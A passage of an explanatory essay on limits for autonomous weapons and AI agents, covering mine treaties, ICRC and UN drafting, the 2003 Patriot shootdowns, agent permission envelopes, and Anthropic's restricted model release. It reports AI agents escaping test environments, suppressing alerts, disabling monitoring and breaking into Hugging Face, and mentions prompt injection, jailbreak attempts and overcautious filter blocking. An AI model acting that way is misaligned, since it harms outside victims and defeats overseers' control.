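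Five European states have since left the ban: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All of them border Russia, which never joined, and Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters attributes the withdrawals to Russian threats. Ukraine tried to suspend its membership in 2025, although the treaty has no procedure for suspension and does not let a country at war leave until the war ends. The five still belong to Amended Protocol II, so the fence rule that most states found inadequate in 1997 is again the main limit on their anti-personnel mines. The rule should work well on a guarded border in peacetime. If Russia invaded and captured the mined ground, the duty to guard the mines could lapse while people were fleeing through them.

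### What armies do now

Most other autonomous weapons have had much tighter limits in practice. According to the ICRC, militaries generally use them only against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. They use most of them only where there are no civilians, or where barriers or other measures keep civilians out. Many stay in one place, and human operators supervise almost all of them and can step in. A typical example is a warship gun that detects an approaching missile and shoots it down within seconds. The SGR-A1 would have been unusual among these weapons if it had fired by itself, because its targets were people.

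The ICRC's finding describes military practice in general terms and is not based on a count. It also depends on the definition, which excludes drones that only lock on to a target a person has already chosen. The ICRC expects the practice to loosen as armies buy swarms and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors find something to attack. Because a loitering munition searches for targets, rather than waiting for threats to approach as a ship's gun does, somebody has to decide beforehand where it may search.

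### Judging every strike in advance

A soldier with a rifle can check the target just before firing. The user of an autonomous weapon instead gives it a target profile, a general description such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user does not know which object will match the profile, or when and where.

The ICRC argues that the law of war requires a human to judge whether an attack is lawful. Since an autonomous weapon needs no human after activation, the user has to make that judgement before switching it on. The user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time until the weapon stops operating. This includes allowing for foreseeable changes, such as refugees filling a road by the afternoon.

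Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. If it began only when the sensor found a target, there might be nobody present to judge it. The ICRC therefore counts each strike as an attack that starts at activation, and points out that Amended Protocol II applies several of its rules from the moment a soldier lays a mine.

Limits on area, time and number make this judgement manageable. Suppose loitering munitions are searching for army trucks, one civilian truck enters each square kilometre every hour, and the software misidentifies 1% of civilian trucks as military.

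| Area searched | Time active | Civilian trucks met | Expected mistaken strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sq km | 1 hour | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 sq km | 1 hour | 100 | 1 |
| 100 sq km | 10 hours | 1,000 | 10 |

A cap of two strikes would hold the loss in the bottom row to two trucks, even if the 1% turned out to be 50% because of an unfamiliar paint colour. It is the only one of the three limits that doesn't rely on an estimate.

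A time limit also keeps the user's information current. If civilians arrive in an area once every ten hours on average, an area that is empty at activation has about a 90% chance of staying empty for an hour, but only about 9% for a day.

The ICRC wants a new treaty to impose all these limits and to allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It also wants to ban any weapon whose effects its user cannot understand, predict and explain. It thinks this ban would probably cover weapons that use machine learning.

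### Military objects and people

Some objects are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Others become lawful targets only for a time, because of where they are or how they are being used. A hotel is a military objective while troops are staying in it. A bus may carry soldiers to the front in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon.

The ICRC would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, for two reasons. The legal status of these objects is unlikely to change between activation and strike, so the user's advance judgement still holds. They are also easier to recognise. A weapon programmed with the sound and shape of a military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one programmed to find the model of pickup truck that soldiers have borrowed may well attack a family driving the same model. In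 the harm formula, this restriction lowers the chance of a misjudgement, and limits on area and time lower the number of encounters.

The rule would not prevent every mistake, since an armoured ambulance can look much like a troop carrier. It would also stop defenders from using autonomous weapons against soldiers who attack on motorcycles or in civilian cars, as Russian soldiers have done in Ukraine. An army might even switch to civilian vehicles to avoid autonomous weapons, which would put civilians in similar vehicles in more danger from other weapons.

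The ICRC would ban all autonomous weapons aimed at people. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on intentions that no sensor detects. The ICRC's example is a civilian who steals weapons from an army base. The civilian loses legal protection from attack during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is to sell the weapons for personal gain. Soldiers can also become protected within seconds by surrendering or collapsing from a wound.

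A commander may be able to get every civilian out of an area, but fences and warning leaflets will not keep out wounded and surrendering soldiers, who are there because the fighting is there. This is the best reason for the ban to apply even in a place like the Korean demilitarised zone. The ICRC adds that such a ban would be most effective if states agreed on it before anyone developed these weapons. Full compliance with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers was possible partly because no army had yet deployed them.

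### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system met most of the ICRC's conditions during the invasion of Iraq. It was deployed to shoot down missiles, human crews supervised it, and there was almost no civilian air traffic overhead, though there were many allied aircraft.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British military inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad, covering missiles available worldwide instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The equipment that identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed without the crew knowing. The battery was also waiting for its main communications equipment, so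 it lacked the wider radar picture that could have corrected the mistake.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and believed a missile was coming at them. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system again reported a missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* that a commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The battery fired because it was set to do so automatically.

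The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later compared the air traffic over Iraq with the heavy missile attack that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were designed for. Allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With dozens of batteries observing those flights, even a very rare error was likely to happen. Patriot units also engaged two allied aircraft, so nearly one in five of these eleven targets was friendly.

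A zone without civilians can still contain many things that a weapon must not hit. Limiting the weapon to military targets did not protect the Tornado either. The rule restricted what the crew could attack, but the Tornado was shot down because the software had classified it as a missile.

### The UN drafts

The CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on elements for a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group decides by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block proposed wording.

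Two clauses of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, recommended physical limits. Under one, states "should" ensure that users could anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting its types of target, where and for how long it operated, and how many engagements it carried out by itself. Under the other, states should keep the weapon within a "defined perimeter" and use it only against military objects, to make harm to civilians less likely. A separate, stricter provision prohibited the use of any weapon whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as the law requires.

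Neither clause set a numerical limit, so a perimeter could have enclosed a square kilometre of sea or a whole province. The term "military objects" was also vague. It might have covered the bus full of soldiers, although the ICRC understood it to mean objects that are military by nature.

In March 2026 the United States rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. That week, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70.

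The target restriction had been removed from the draft by July. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that this removal, and the lack of any ban on weapons aimed at people, significantly weakened the draft. It proposed one sentence to restore the restriction and another to prohibit any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The perimeter requirement was probably removed at the same time, since it was in the same clause as the target restriction and the list of measures had shrunk from five to four.

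The group adopted its final report late on 4 September. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it at a meeting to prepare for the November conference, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report kept a definition of these weapons, the prohibitions that follow from existing law, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures for carrying out that requirement, and provisions on reducing risk and on accountability.

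The general limits on targets, time and area most likely survived among those measures. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records In den Bosch telling delegates on 3 September that one measure essentially followed the group's 2023 report, which had recommended such limits. The changes he listed that day removed a paragraph telling states not to make or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and did not restore the perimeter or the target restriction. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced through important deletions at the last minute.

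The definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A United Nations transcript of the last day records how the chair wanted delegates to read it. Soldiers who pick out a particular formation and send a weapon to attack it have themselves chosen a "specific group of targets". The definition applies if they instead send the weapon to find any tank in an area, because the weapon then selects the target. Limits on area and time therefore matter most in the uses the definition covers.

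A post by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, said that the report did little more than repeat existing law. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Two more years

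The question then went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva. In October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol over fifteen days in each of the next two years, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). By the middle of the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

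On 21 November the conference gave the expert group a mandate to work out an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, Jurist reported. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

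Russia and the United States were the most prominent opponents of a treaty mandate. Russia argues that the law of war already applies in full to these weapons, that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own methods of human control. It also says that autonomous weapons could make the law easier to follow. The United States has long held that existing law is a suitable framework, and at the conference it preferred voluntary norms.

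Existing law covers the worst cases. Sending a loitering munition to attack anything that moves in a town is already illegal, with or without a rule confining the weapon to a set area. A weapon that recognises tanks well could also do less harm than unobserved artillery fire, so a badly written ban might lead to more civilian deaths.

The argument's weakness is that states disagree about what existing law requires. Türkiye joined the September consensus only after stating that even provisions worded as "must" bind each state only to the extent of its own obligations. It noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the presumption of civilian status. The United States is not a party either. The fence rule for mines shows what a specific agreement can add. In 1996, general law already required armies to take precautions for civilians, but it did not specify that officers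 must put up signs, post guards and clear the mines before leaving.

### Finding an empty place or emptying one

The December wording required a perimeter but not a check on who was inside it. A commander could therefore comply by using the weapon only where there was nobody to harm, such as far out at sea, or by drawing the perimeter around a farming district, ordering everybody out and switching the weapon on when the deadline to leave passed. A perimeter clause may return in the next two years of drafting.

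The ICRC's formula is stricter because it allows use only where civilians are absent. It would forbid the weapon in a district where people had ignored the order to evacuate. But it would also give a commander who wanted to use the weapon a reason to remove them by force first, and it would not clearly prohibit that.

Other rules limit that temptation. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupying army may evacuate an area only if the inhabitants' safety or imperative military reasons demand it, and must bring people home once fighting there has ended. Wanting to use a particular weapon is hardly an imperative reason if another would do. The ICRC similarly says that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an army from precautions that would have been feasible with a different one. If a human drone pilot could tell the farmers from the fighters, the law may require the army to use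 the piloted drone and leave the farmers where they are.

The temptation to clear civilians from an area depends on what the weapon attacks. A navy has little reason to clear fishermen off a coast if its weapon recognises only submarines. An army has a reason to close the roads if its weapon attacks trucks, and to remove everybody if it attacks people. So if the September text kept limits on area but dropped the restriction to military objects, the loss is more serious than it looks, because the text left room for the weapons that give armed forces the most reason to empty an area.

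Drafters could borrow from the mine rules by requiring the user to confirm that the area is empty, keep watching it, switch the weapon off when somebody enters, and make the land safe before leaving. An army that had to do all this would find the weapon burdensome to use in a populated district, and might look for an area that was already empty. The mine rules do not make the army pay the farmer whose field is behind the fence, and drafters should not repeat that omission.

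## AI agents: limits on tools, data, money and users

An AI agent acts through software, so its operator has to restrict what it can open, change, send and spend. Together these limits form the agent's deployment envelope. A good envelope lets a company use an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. If the envelope fails, the agent may reach the computers of people who didn't know it existed.

### What a deployment envelope contains

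Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers. The envelope might look like this, with invented limits.

| Part | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read invoices, look up orders, schedule payments | The agent's software offers no other functions |
| Websites | The bank and the accounting service | The network blocks every other address |
| Files | The invoice folder, for reading only | File permissions |
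| Accounts | A login of its own, with no access to payroll | The accounting service |
| Spending | $5,000 per invoice and $200,000 a day | The bank |
| Duration | One run each night, lasting up to two hours | A timer that cancels the login |
| Users | Four people in the accounts department | Sign-in checks |
| Approval | New suppliers and changed bank details | A hold that only an employee can release |

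Several of these limits overlap, which is useful when one of them fails. If a fault gave the agent an extra tool for sending files, the network would still block most destinations. The separate login matters too, because an agent using the finance director's login would have all of the director's access.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, turns such a list into a formal record called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. It notes that organisations can usually describe what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be allowed to do. It therefore separates autonomy, the extent to which the agent decides for itself how to pursue a goal, from authority, the permissions it has. For example, a research agent might plan its own work for hours but have permission only to read.

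Each profile covers one agent in one workflow, so a company that uses the same software to pay invoices and answer customers needs two profiles. The profile sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It assigns a checkpoint and an approver to any action with serious consequences, and names the people accountable for the agent. The playbook advises companies to start with narrow permissions and widen them only after new tests. Whoever deploys the agent is responsible for these limits, whereas a car's operational design domain (ODD) is set by its maker.

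Agents could also get around their limits by calling other agents. Under the playbook's rule, the called agent may do only what both agents have permission to do. If a research agent with no authority to spend asks the invoice agent to pay somebody, the invoice agent has to refuse.

### Limits in software and instructions to the model

A company could limit an agent's payments by writing "never pay more than $5,000" in the model's instructions or by having the bank refuse larger payments. The bank's limit works whatever the model does, but the instruction works only if the model follows it every time, including at the end of a long task and after reading messages that contradict it. The difference resembles the one between Waymo's service area and the warnings in Tesla's manual, except that the instruction is given to the machine rather than the driver. Models usually follow clear instructions,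 so an instruction is more reliable than a warning that a driver may never read, but an agent that makes thousands of payments could still break it on some of them.

The World Economic Forum's playbook makes the same distinction. Developers can influence a model through training and instructions, or they can restrict the software around it, which can refuse an action before it takes effect. The playbook recommends focusing on controls that people can observe and enforce in the whole system, especially over tools and serious actions. It also advises against relying only on AI oversight for any critical boundary, so a second model that reviews payments should not be the only safeguard.

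Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents that both appeared in 2025, let users require approval for some actions. They can also run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the internet. A user can ask the agent in plain language to leave a folder alone, but if the agent tried to change the folder anyway, only a permission rule or a sandbox would block it.

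Instructions are still necessary because software can check only what somebody has defined precisely. It can compare a payment with a list of suppliers and a maximum amount, but it cannot easily tell whether a consultant did the work on the invoice. An instruction to question inflated bills relies on the model to recognize them. Software limits can also be wrong, for example if someone types $50,000 instead of $5,000 or forgets to cancel an old login.

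Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions works best when requests are few. If 400 payments a day need approval, one employee working eight hours without a break has 72 seconds for each. The playbook describes a supervision paradox in which agents may act faster than people can review, and tired reviewers start to defer to the agent. It suggests rotating the approvers and testing them with cases whose correct answer is known. Including known frauds among these tests also means approvers see fraud more often, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. But the simplest remedy is to let the agent take harmless, reversible actions alone and require approval only for the rest.

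### Khlaaf's operational design domain for AI

The idea of giving AI software an operational design domain (ODD) is older than most of today's agents. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argued that assessors were testing general properties of AI systems without specifying where they would be used. The setting matters because a language model good enough to suggest recipes may be dangerous in a hospital.

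Many AI developers equate safety with alignment, which means getting a system to act in line with human values and goals. Khlaaf treats alignment as one of the requirements a system should meet, whereas safety engineers ask what harm a system could do even if it met all its requirements. That harm depends on how the system is used, so nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

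Khlaaf's ODD has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard arises, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and assets such as money and data. The assessor chooses one application and works through combinations of the other categories to look for hazards. Each hazard gets a score based on its probability and severity. The developer adds safeguards and repeats the scoring until the remaining risk is acceptable.

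For the invoice agent, this could reveal a problem that the table of permissions would not show. If the fraud check works poorly on invoices in Polish, it may hold up honest Polish suppliers more often than other honest suppliers. Khlaaf counts people as involved if a system makes judgements about them, and includes language and national origin as protected characteristics. This fills part of the gap in Robbins's list, which described the machine thoroughly but could leave out the people around it.

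The categories are much less useful as operating limits. Software cannot check for "finance" before each payment the way a car can check its position on a map. Khlaaf's ODD helps people find hazards, but somebody still has to write limits like those in the Forum's profile. The scoring also needs a probability of failure, and Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate that for machine learning. Developers have tested general-purpose models extensively since 2023, but mostly for particular dangers such as cyberattacks, which is consistent with Khlaaf's view that nobody can test every use at once.

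### Paying 10,000 invoices

The effect of combining limits with recognition is easiest to see with money. Suppose the invoice agent receives 10,000 invoices in a year, and 50 of them are fraudulent, each for $20,000. Paying all 50 would lose $1 million.

If the agent relies on recognition alone, it compares every invoice with orders and delivery records. It misses 2% of the frauds, in this case one fraud, which causes a loss of $20,000.

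With restriction alone, the agent does no checking. It can pay only suppliers on an allowlist, a list of approved payees, and at most $5,000 per invoice. An employee has to release the balance of a larger bill, and the example assumes that the employee then notices any fraud. Forty-five of the frauds come from unlisted suppliers, so the agent pays them nothing. The other five come from listed suppliers, perhaps because criminals have taken over their email accounts, and cost the company $25,000 in total.

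| Arrangement | Frauds that get past the allowlist | Share missed | Loss on each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking, no limits | 50 | 2% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Allowlist and cap, no checking | 5 | 100% | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Allowlist, cap and checking | 5 | 2% | $5,000 | $500 |

The allowlist cuts the number of frauds by a factor of ten and the cap cuts the loss on each by a factor of four, so together they cut the expected loss 40-fold. Switching off the checks raises the share of frauds missed by a factor of 50, so the company's expected loss is a quarter higher with the limits alone than with the checks alone. With both the checks and the limits, the company has roughly a one-in-ten chance of losing $5,000 in a year and will probably lose nothing.

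The $500 figure is probably too low, because it is based on the checks working as well on listed suppliers as on strangers. A fraudulent invoice from a real supplier's account will look right and may refer to a genuine order. If the checks missed 20% of these frauds, the expected loss would be $5,000, which is still a quarter of the loss with checking alone.

A criminal who knows about the cap can also get around it by splitting a $20,000 invoice into four invoices for $5,000. If all five did this and nobody checked, the company would lose $100,000. A monthly limit for each supplier would prevent most of that loss.

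Honest suppliers who are not yet on the list bear much of the cost of this arrangement. Suppose new suppliers send 300 genuine invoices averaging $3,000, and payment takes two extra weeks while the company vets them. If the suppliers borrow the $900,000 they are owed for those two weeks at 10% a year, they pay about $3,500 in interest. The company expects to lose $19,500 less than it would with checking alone.

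On these numbers the allowlist is worth having, but the company gets the benefit while the suppliers pay for the delay. A small supplier that cannot borrow might struggle to pay its staff. The company could cover the suppliers' interest and still come out about $16,000 ahead, before the cost of vetting. If it doesn't cover the interest, it has little reason to vet suppliers quickly, which is a mild case of moral hazard.

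### Where the comparison with cars weakens

An agent's envelope, like a car's ODD, lists operating conditions and should lead to a safe stop when they no longer hold. But outsiders write much of what an agent reads, and the agent receives both that material and its instructions as text. A sentence in an invoice can therefore act as a command, a problem known as prompt injection. By contrast, a defaced stop sign will not normally give a car a new destination. The World Economic Forum lists prompt injection among the common ways that agents cause harm, along with excessive permissions and tools that leak data.

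The company cannot keep outsiders' text away from the invoice agent, because suppliers write the invoices. For other agents, a list of approved websites helps only partly, since an approved site may carry comments from anybody. Limiting what the agent can do after reading is safer. If the invoice agent has no way to change a supplier's bank details, an instruction to change them will have no effect.

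A single tool can also give an agent wide reach. A car confined to 60 square miles can do harm only there, but an agent with a web browser, one entry in a list of tools, can order goods, publish messages and submit official forms. For each connection an agent makes through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to link models to tools and data, the playbook recommends recording its scope and the conditions for cancelling it. Tools can be more dangerous together than separately. An agent that only reads customer files and an agent that only sends emails may each be harmless, but an agent that does both can leak the files.

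The operating conditions for a general-purpose agent don't fit on a short list either. A carmaker can cover most of the relevant conditions by specifying roads, speed, weather and light. An agent told to organise a conference may have to sign contracts, handle medical information about guests and book flights. Even Khlaaf's main subcategories produce more than 6,000 combinations for a single application. No team will study them all, so developers have to guess which ones matter.

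One response is to give a general-purpose model a narrow job. The playbook recommends an agent only when people can state the goal and the limits but not every step. If they know every step, ordinary automation will be more predictable.

An AI agent, unlike a self-driving car, may search for gaps in its limits and find a way around one simply because it blocks the quickest route to its goal. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Testing these limits under ordinary conditions is therefore not enough. Under the playbook, testers should simulate attacks and allow for the possibility that an agent behaves deceptively during a test.

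In some ways, software is easier to control than a car. A company can first run its agent on a copy of the payment system with no real money, record every action, and cancel the agent's login in seconds. Under the playbook, a company should have ways to pause an agent, remove its access and undo its work before the agent goes live. But a company cannot take back an email that a competitor has read, and a bank may be unable to recover money that a criminal has withdrawn. The playbook therefore recommends stricter limits on actions that cannot be reversed.

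### Mythos for a few users and Fable for everyone

In 2026 Anthropic used both restriction and recognition to release very similar models. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Citing the large increase in the model's capabilities, Anthropic did not make it generally available and instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. According to its *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Willison (2026) supported the decision the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary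 to me*.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, and each had to meet its security requirements. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need access to the most advanced tools of this kind. The programme, with about 200 partners, had reached at most one in a thousand of them. Organisations outside the programme still benefited when a partner fixed software they also used, but they could not use the model to check their own software.

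Limiting who can use a model works only if it keeps everyone else out. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that a small group of outsiders gained access on the day of the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. A list of approved users offers no protection against someone who has already got past it, so the good outcome depended largely on who the outsiders happened to be.

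On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. A second version, Claude Mythos 5, went only to approved users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) confirms that the two share an underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about certain subjects, mainly cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. So anybody can use Fable, but its safety depends on recognising dangerous requests.

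According to the announcement, the classifiers intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the flagged requests are harmless. The great majority of flagged sessions probably are. If one session in 10,000 has a harmful purpose and the classifiers redirect 5% of sessions, they would redirect 50,000 out of a million, and at least 49,900 of those would be harmless. The same base-rate problem made it hard to pick out guerrillas among villagers, but here a mistake usually just gives the user a somewhat worse answer, so Anthropic can set a cautious threshold.

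The burden is less trivial for some users. At launch, Anthropic redirected most questions about biology and chemistry, so a gene therapy researcher would have lost much of the benefit of the new model. Fortune (2026) noted that users had complained about unnecessary blocking by earlier Anthropic models. The company planned to let some biomedical researchers use the model without the biology safeguards, which again limits who has access because recognition is too crude.

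Recognition can also miss dangerous requests. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could defeat the classifiers, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of forbidden request. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to detect. To help detect them, it keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, which means honest users also give up some privacy.

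A week before it released Fable, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for such a release. When it announced Fable, it described the safeguards as robust enough. It may have finished its tests in between, or it may have accepted more risk than it had implied. The test results support the first explanation, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to release the model.

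Soon afterwards, a US export-control directive made Anthropic suspend both new models for everyone, and the company later restored them. Suspending a model prevents its misuse, but this suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the security teams Anthropic had chosen to protect everyone else.

### What outsiders pay when an agent gets out

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation and didn't know about the boundary set for it, so it could not have stayed outside that boundary.

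Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal data and login credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The company later found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data, presumably referring to its own customers. If so, an account of the harm to OpenAI and its customers alone would have omitted all five datasets. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agents had also entered a customer's account on Modal, a cloud computing platform.

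Even if nobody misuses the data, the victim has to work out what happened, replace credentials and contact customers. The Record reported that Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work. Investigators have to ask about an attack in much the same terms as attackers would, so a filter that checks only the request cannot easily tell them apart. Safeguards meant to prevent attacks therefore added to the harm already done to Hugging Face by agents that had gone beyond their limits. Giving verified defenders access to the models for such work would help, provided they can get it before an incident.

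The operator holds some of the information the victim needs. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. The amount is debatable, but the case for the records is strong, because only they could show everything the agents did outside Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI has since published a technical report and an independent one.

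The World Economic Forum recommends capping what an agent costs to run. A cap protects the operator's budget but does not prevent harm to others. An agent using a few dollars of computing can do far more than a few dollars' worth of damage on another company's servers, so the operator also has to limit where the agent can act.

An AI safety group sued OpenAI in September (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The group is asking a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again and argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI says the case has no merit.

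California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

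The state's central claim is that the break-in was foreseeable. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment. It also alleges that the company deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, although it includes them in public releases. There can be a good reason to test without safeguards, since they may hide some of what a model can do. But the boundary of the test environment is then the only protection, as the boundary is in a zone where the operator has switched recognition off.

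California says in a complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators detailed information. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

OpenAI replied that it had notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing such behaviour. It also objected that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That objection is a reasonable argument for industry-wide rules, but it is less helpful as a defence to this claim, because a problem that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee.

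The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, surrender any profits from them, and pay restitution. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, far less than the $100 million of computing power that Hugging Face requested. The court could count many more violations, however, for instance by treating misleading statements to the public separately.

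The penalties would go to public funds. Restitution under this law generally returns money that a defendant has taken from people, and OpenAI did not receive the money Hugging Face spent on its investigation. To recover that money, Hugging Face would probably have to settle with OpenAI or bring its own lawsuit.

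## Does a declared boundary excuse the operator? The arguments and the cases compared

An operator who announces a boundary beforehand has an excuse that OpenAI lacked after the Hugging Face break-in. Motoring groups made a version of it against jaywalkers in the 1920s, and soldiers have made it about free-fire zones and Gaza's yellow line. It goes roughly like this:

1. The operator announced the boundary.
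2. The people affected knew where it was.
3. They could have stayed out.
4. So anyone inside has either accepted the risk or shown hostility.
5. So the operator need not distinguish among the people inside.

### Testing the excuse

An announcement has to come early enough for people to act on it. In The National's *No safe zones in Gaza* (2024), ICRC spokesman Hisham Mhanna said that an Israeli evacuation order for the eastern parts of Khan Younis and Rafah arrived 20 hours after the fighting there had begun. The order may have helped people who were still alive and able to walk, but it cannot shift responsibility onto anyone hurt in those 20 hours.

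People may also misunderstand a declared boundary. A stranger to Tempe could easily have trusted the brick path on Mill Avenue over the signs.

Whether people could have stayed out depends partly on the size of the zone. From early March 2026 the Israeli military ordered people to leave more than 100 towns and villages in Lebanon. Diakonia's *QA Evacuation orders in Lebanon* (2026), from a Swedish aid organisation's centre for the law of war, cites an estimate that the orders covered about 1,470 square kilometres, or 14% of the country, and often required people to leave at once. The available shelters could not hold everyone who was displaced. Somebody with a car and relatives in the north could leave, but somebody looking after a bedridden parent may have been unable to, in which case the third step is false for them.

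The fourth step combines two separate conclusions, that a person inside the zone has accepted the risk and that he is hostile. A Vietnamese farmer who went back into a strike zone to cut rice may have known that shells could fall there. At most he accepted the danger of an accident that the gunners could not reasonably avoid. He did not agree to be their target. Whether he was hostile depends on what he was doing or intended to do, and his presence in his own field is poor evidence of hostility. If he did accept a risk, that might reduce the compensation he could fairly ask for, as carelessness might reduce a pedestrian's claim against a driver, but the gunners would still have a duty to avoid hitting him if they could.

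The last step fails in law even when all the earlier ones hold. Diakonia considers Israel's broad orders in Lebanon unlawful and thinks they were neither effective warnings nor justified evacuations. William Biggerstaff, who teaches at the US Naval War College, gives armies far more latitude in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. He thinks a warning can be general, need not specify when or where an attack will come, and is unnecessary if it would ruin the attack. He also doubts that Israel's call to leave northern Gaza was a compulsory order. But he agrees with Diakonia that civilians who refuse to leave keep their immunity, and adds that commanders must still count them when weighing expected civilian harm against military gain.

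### Kasher and Yadlin against Margalit and Walzer

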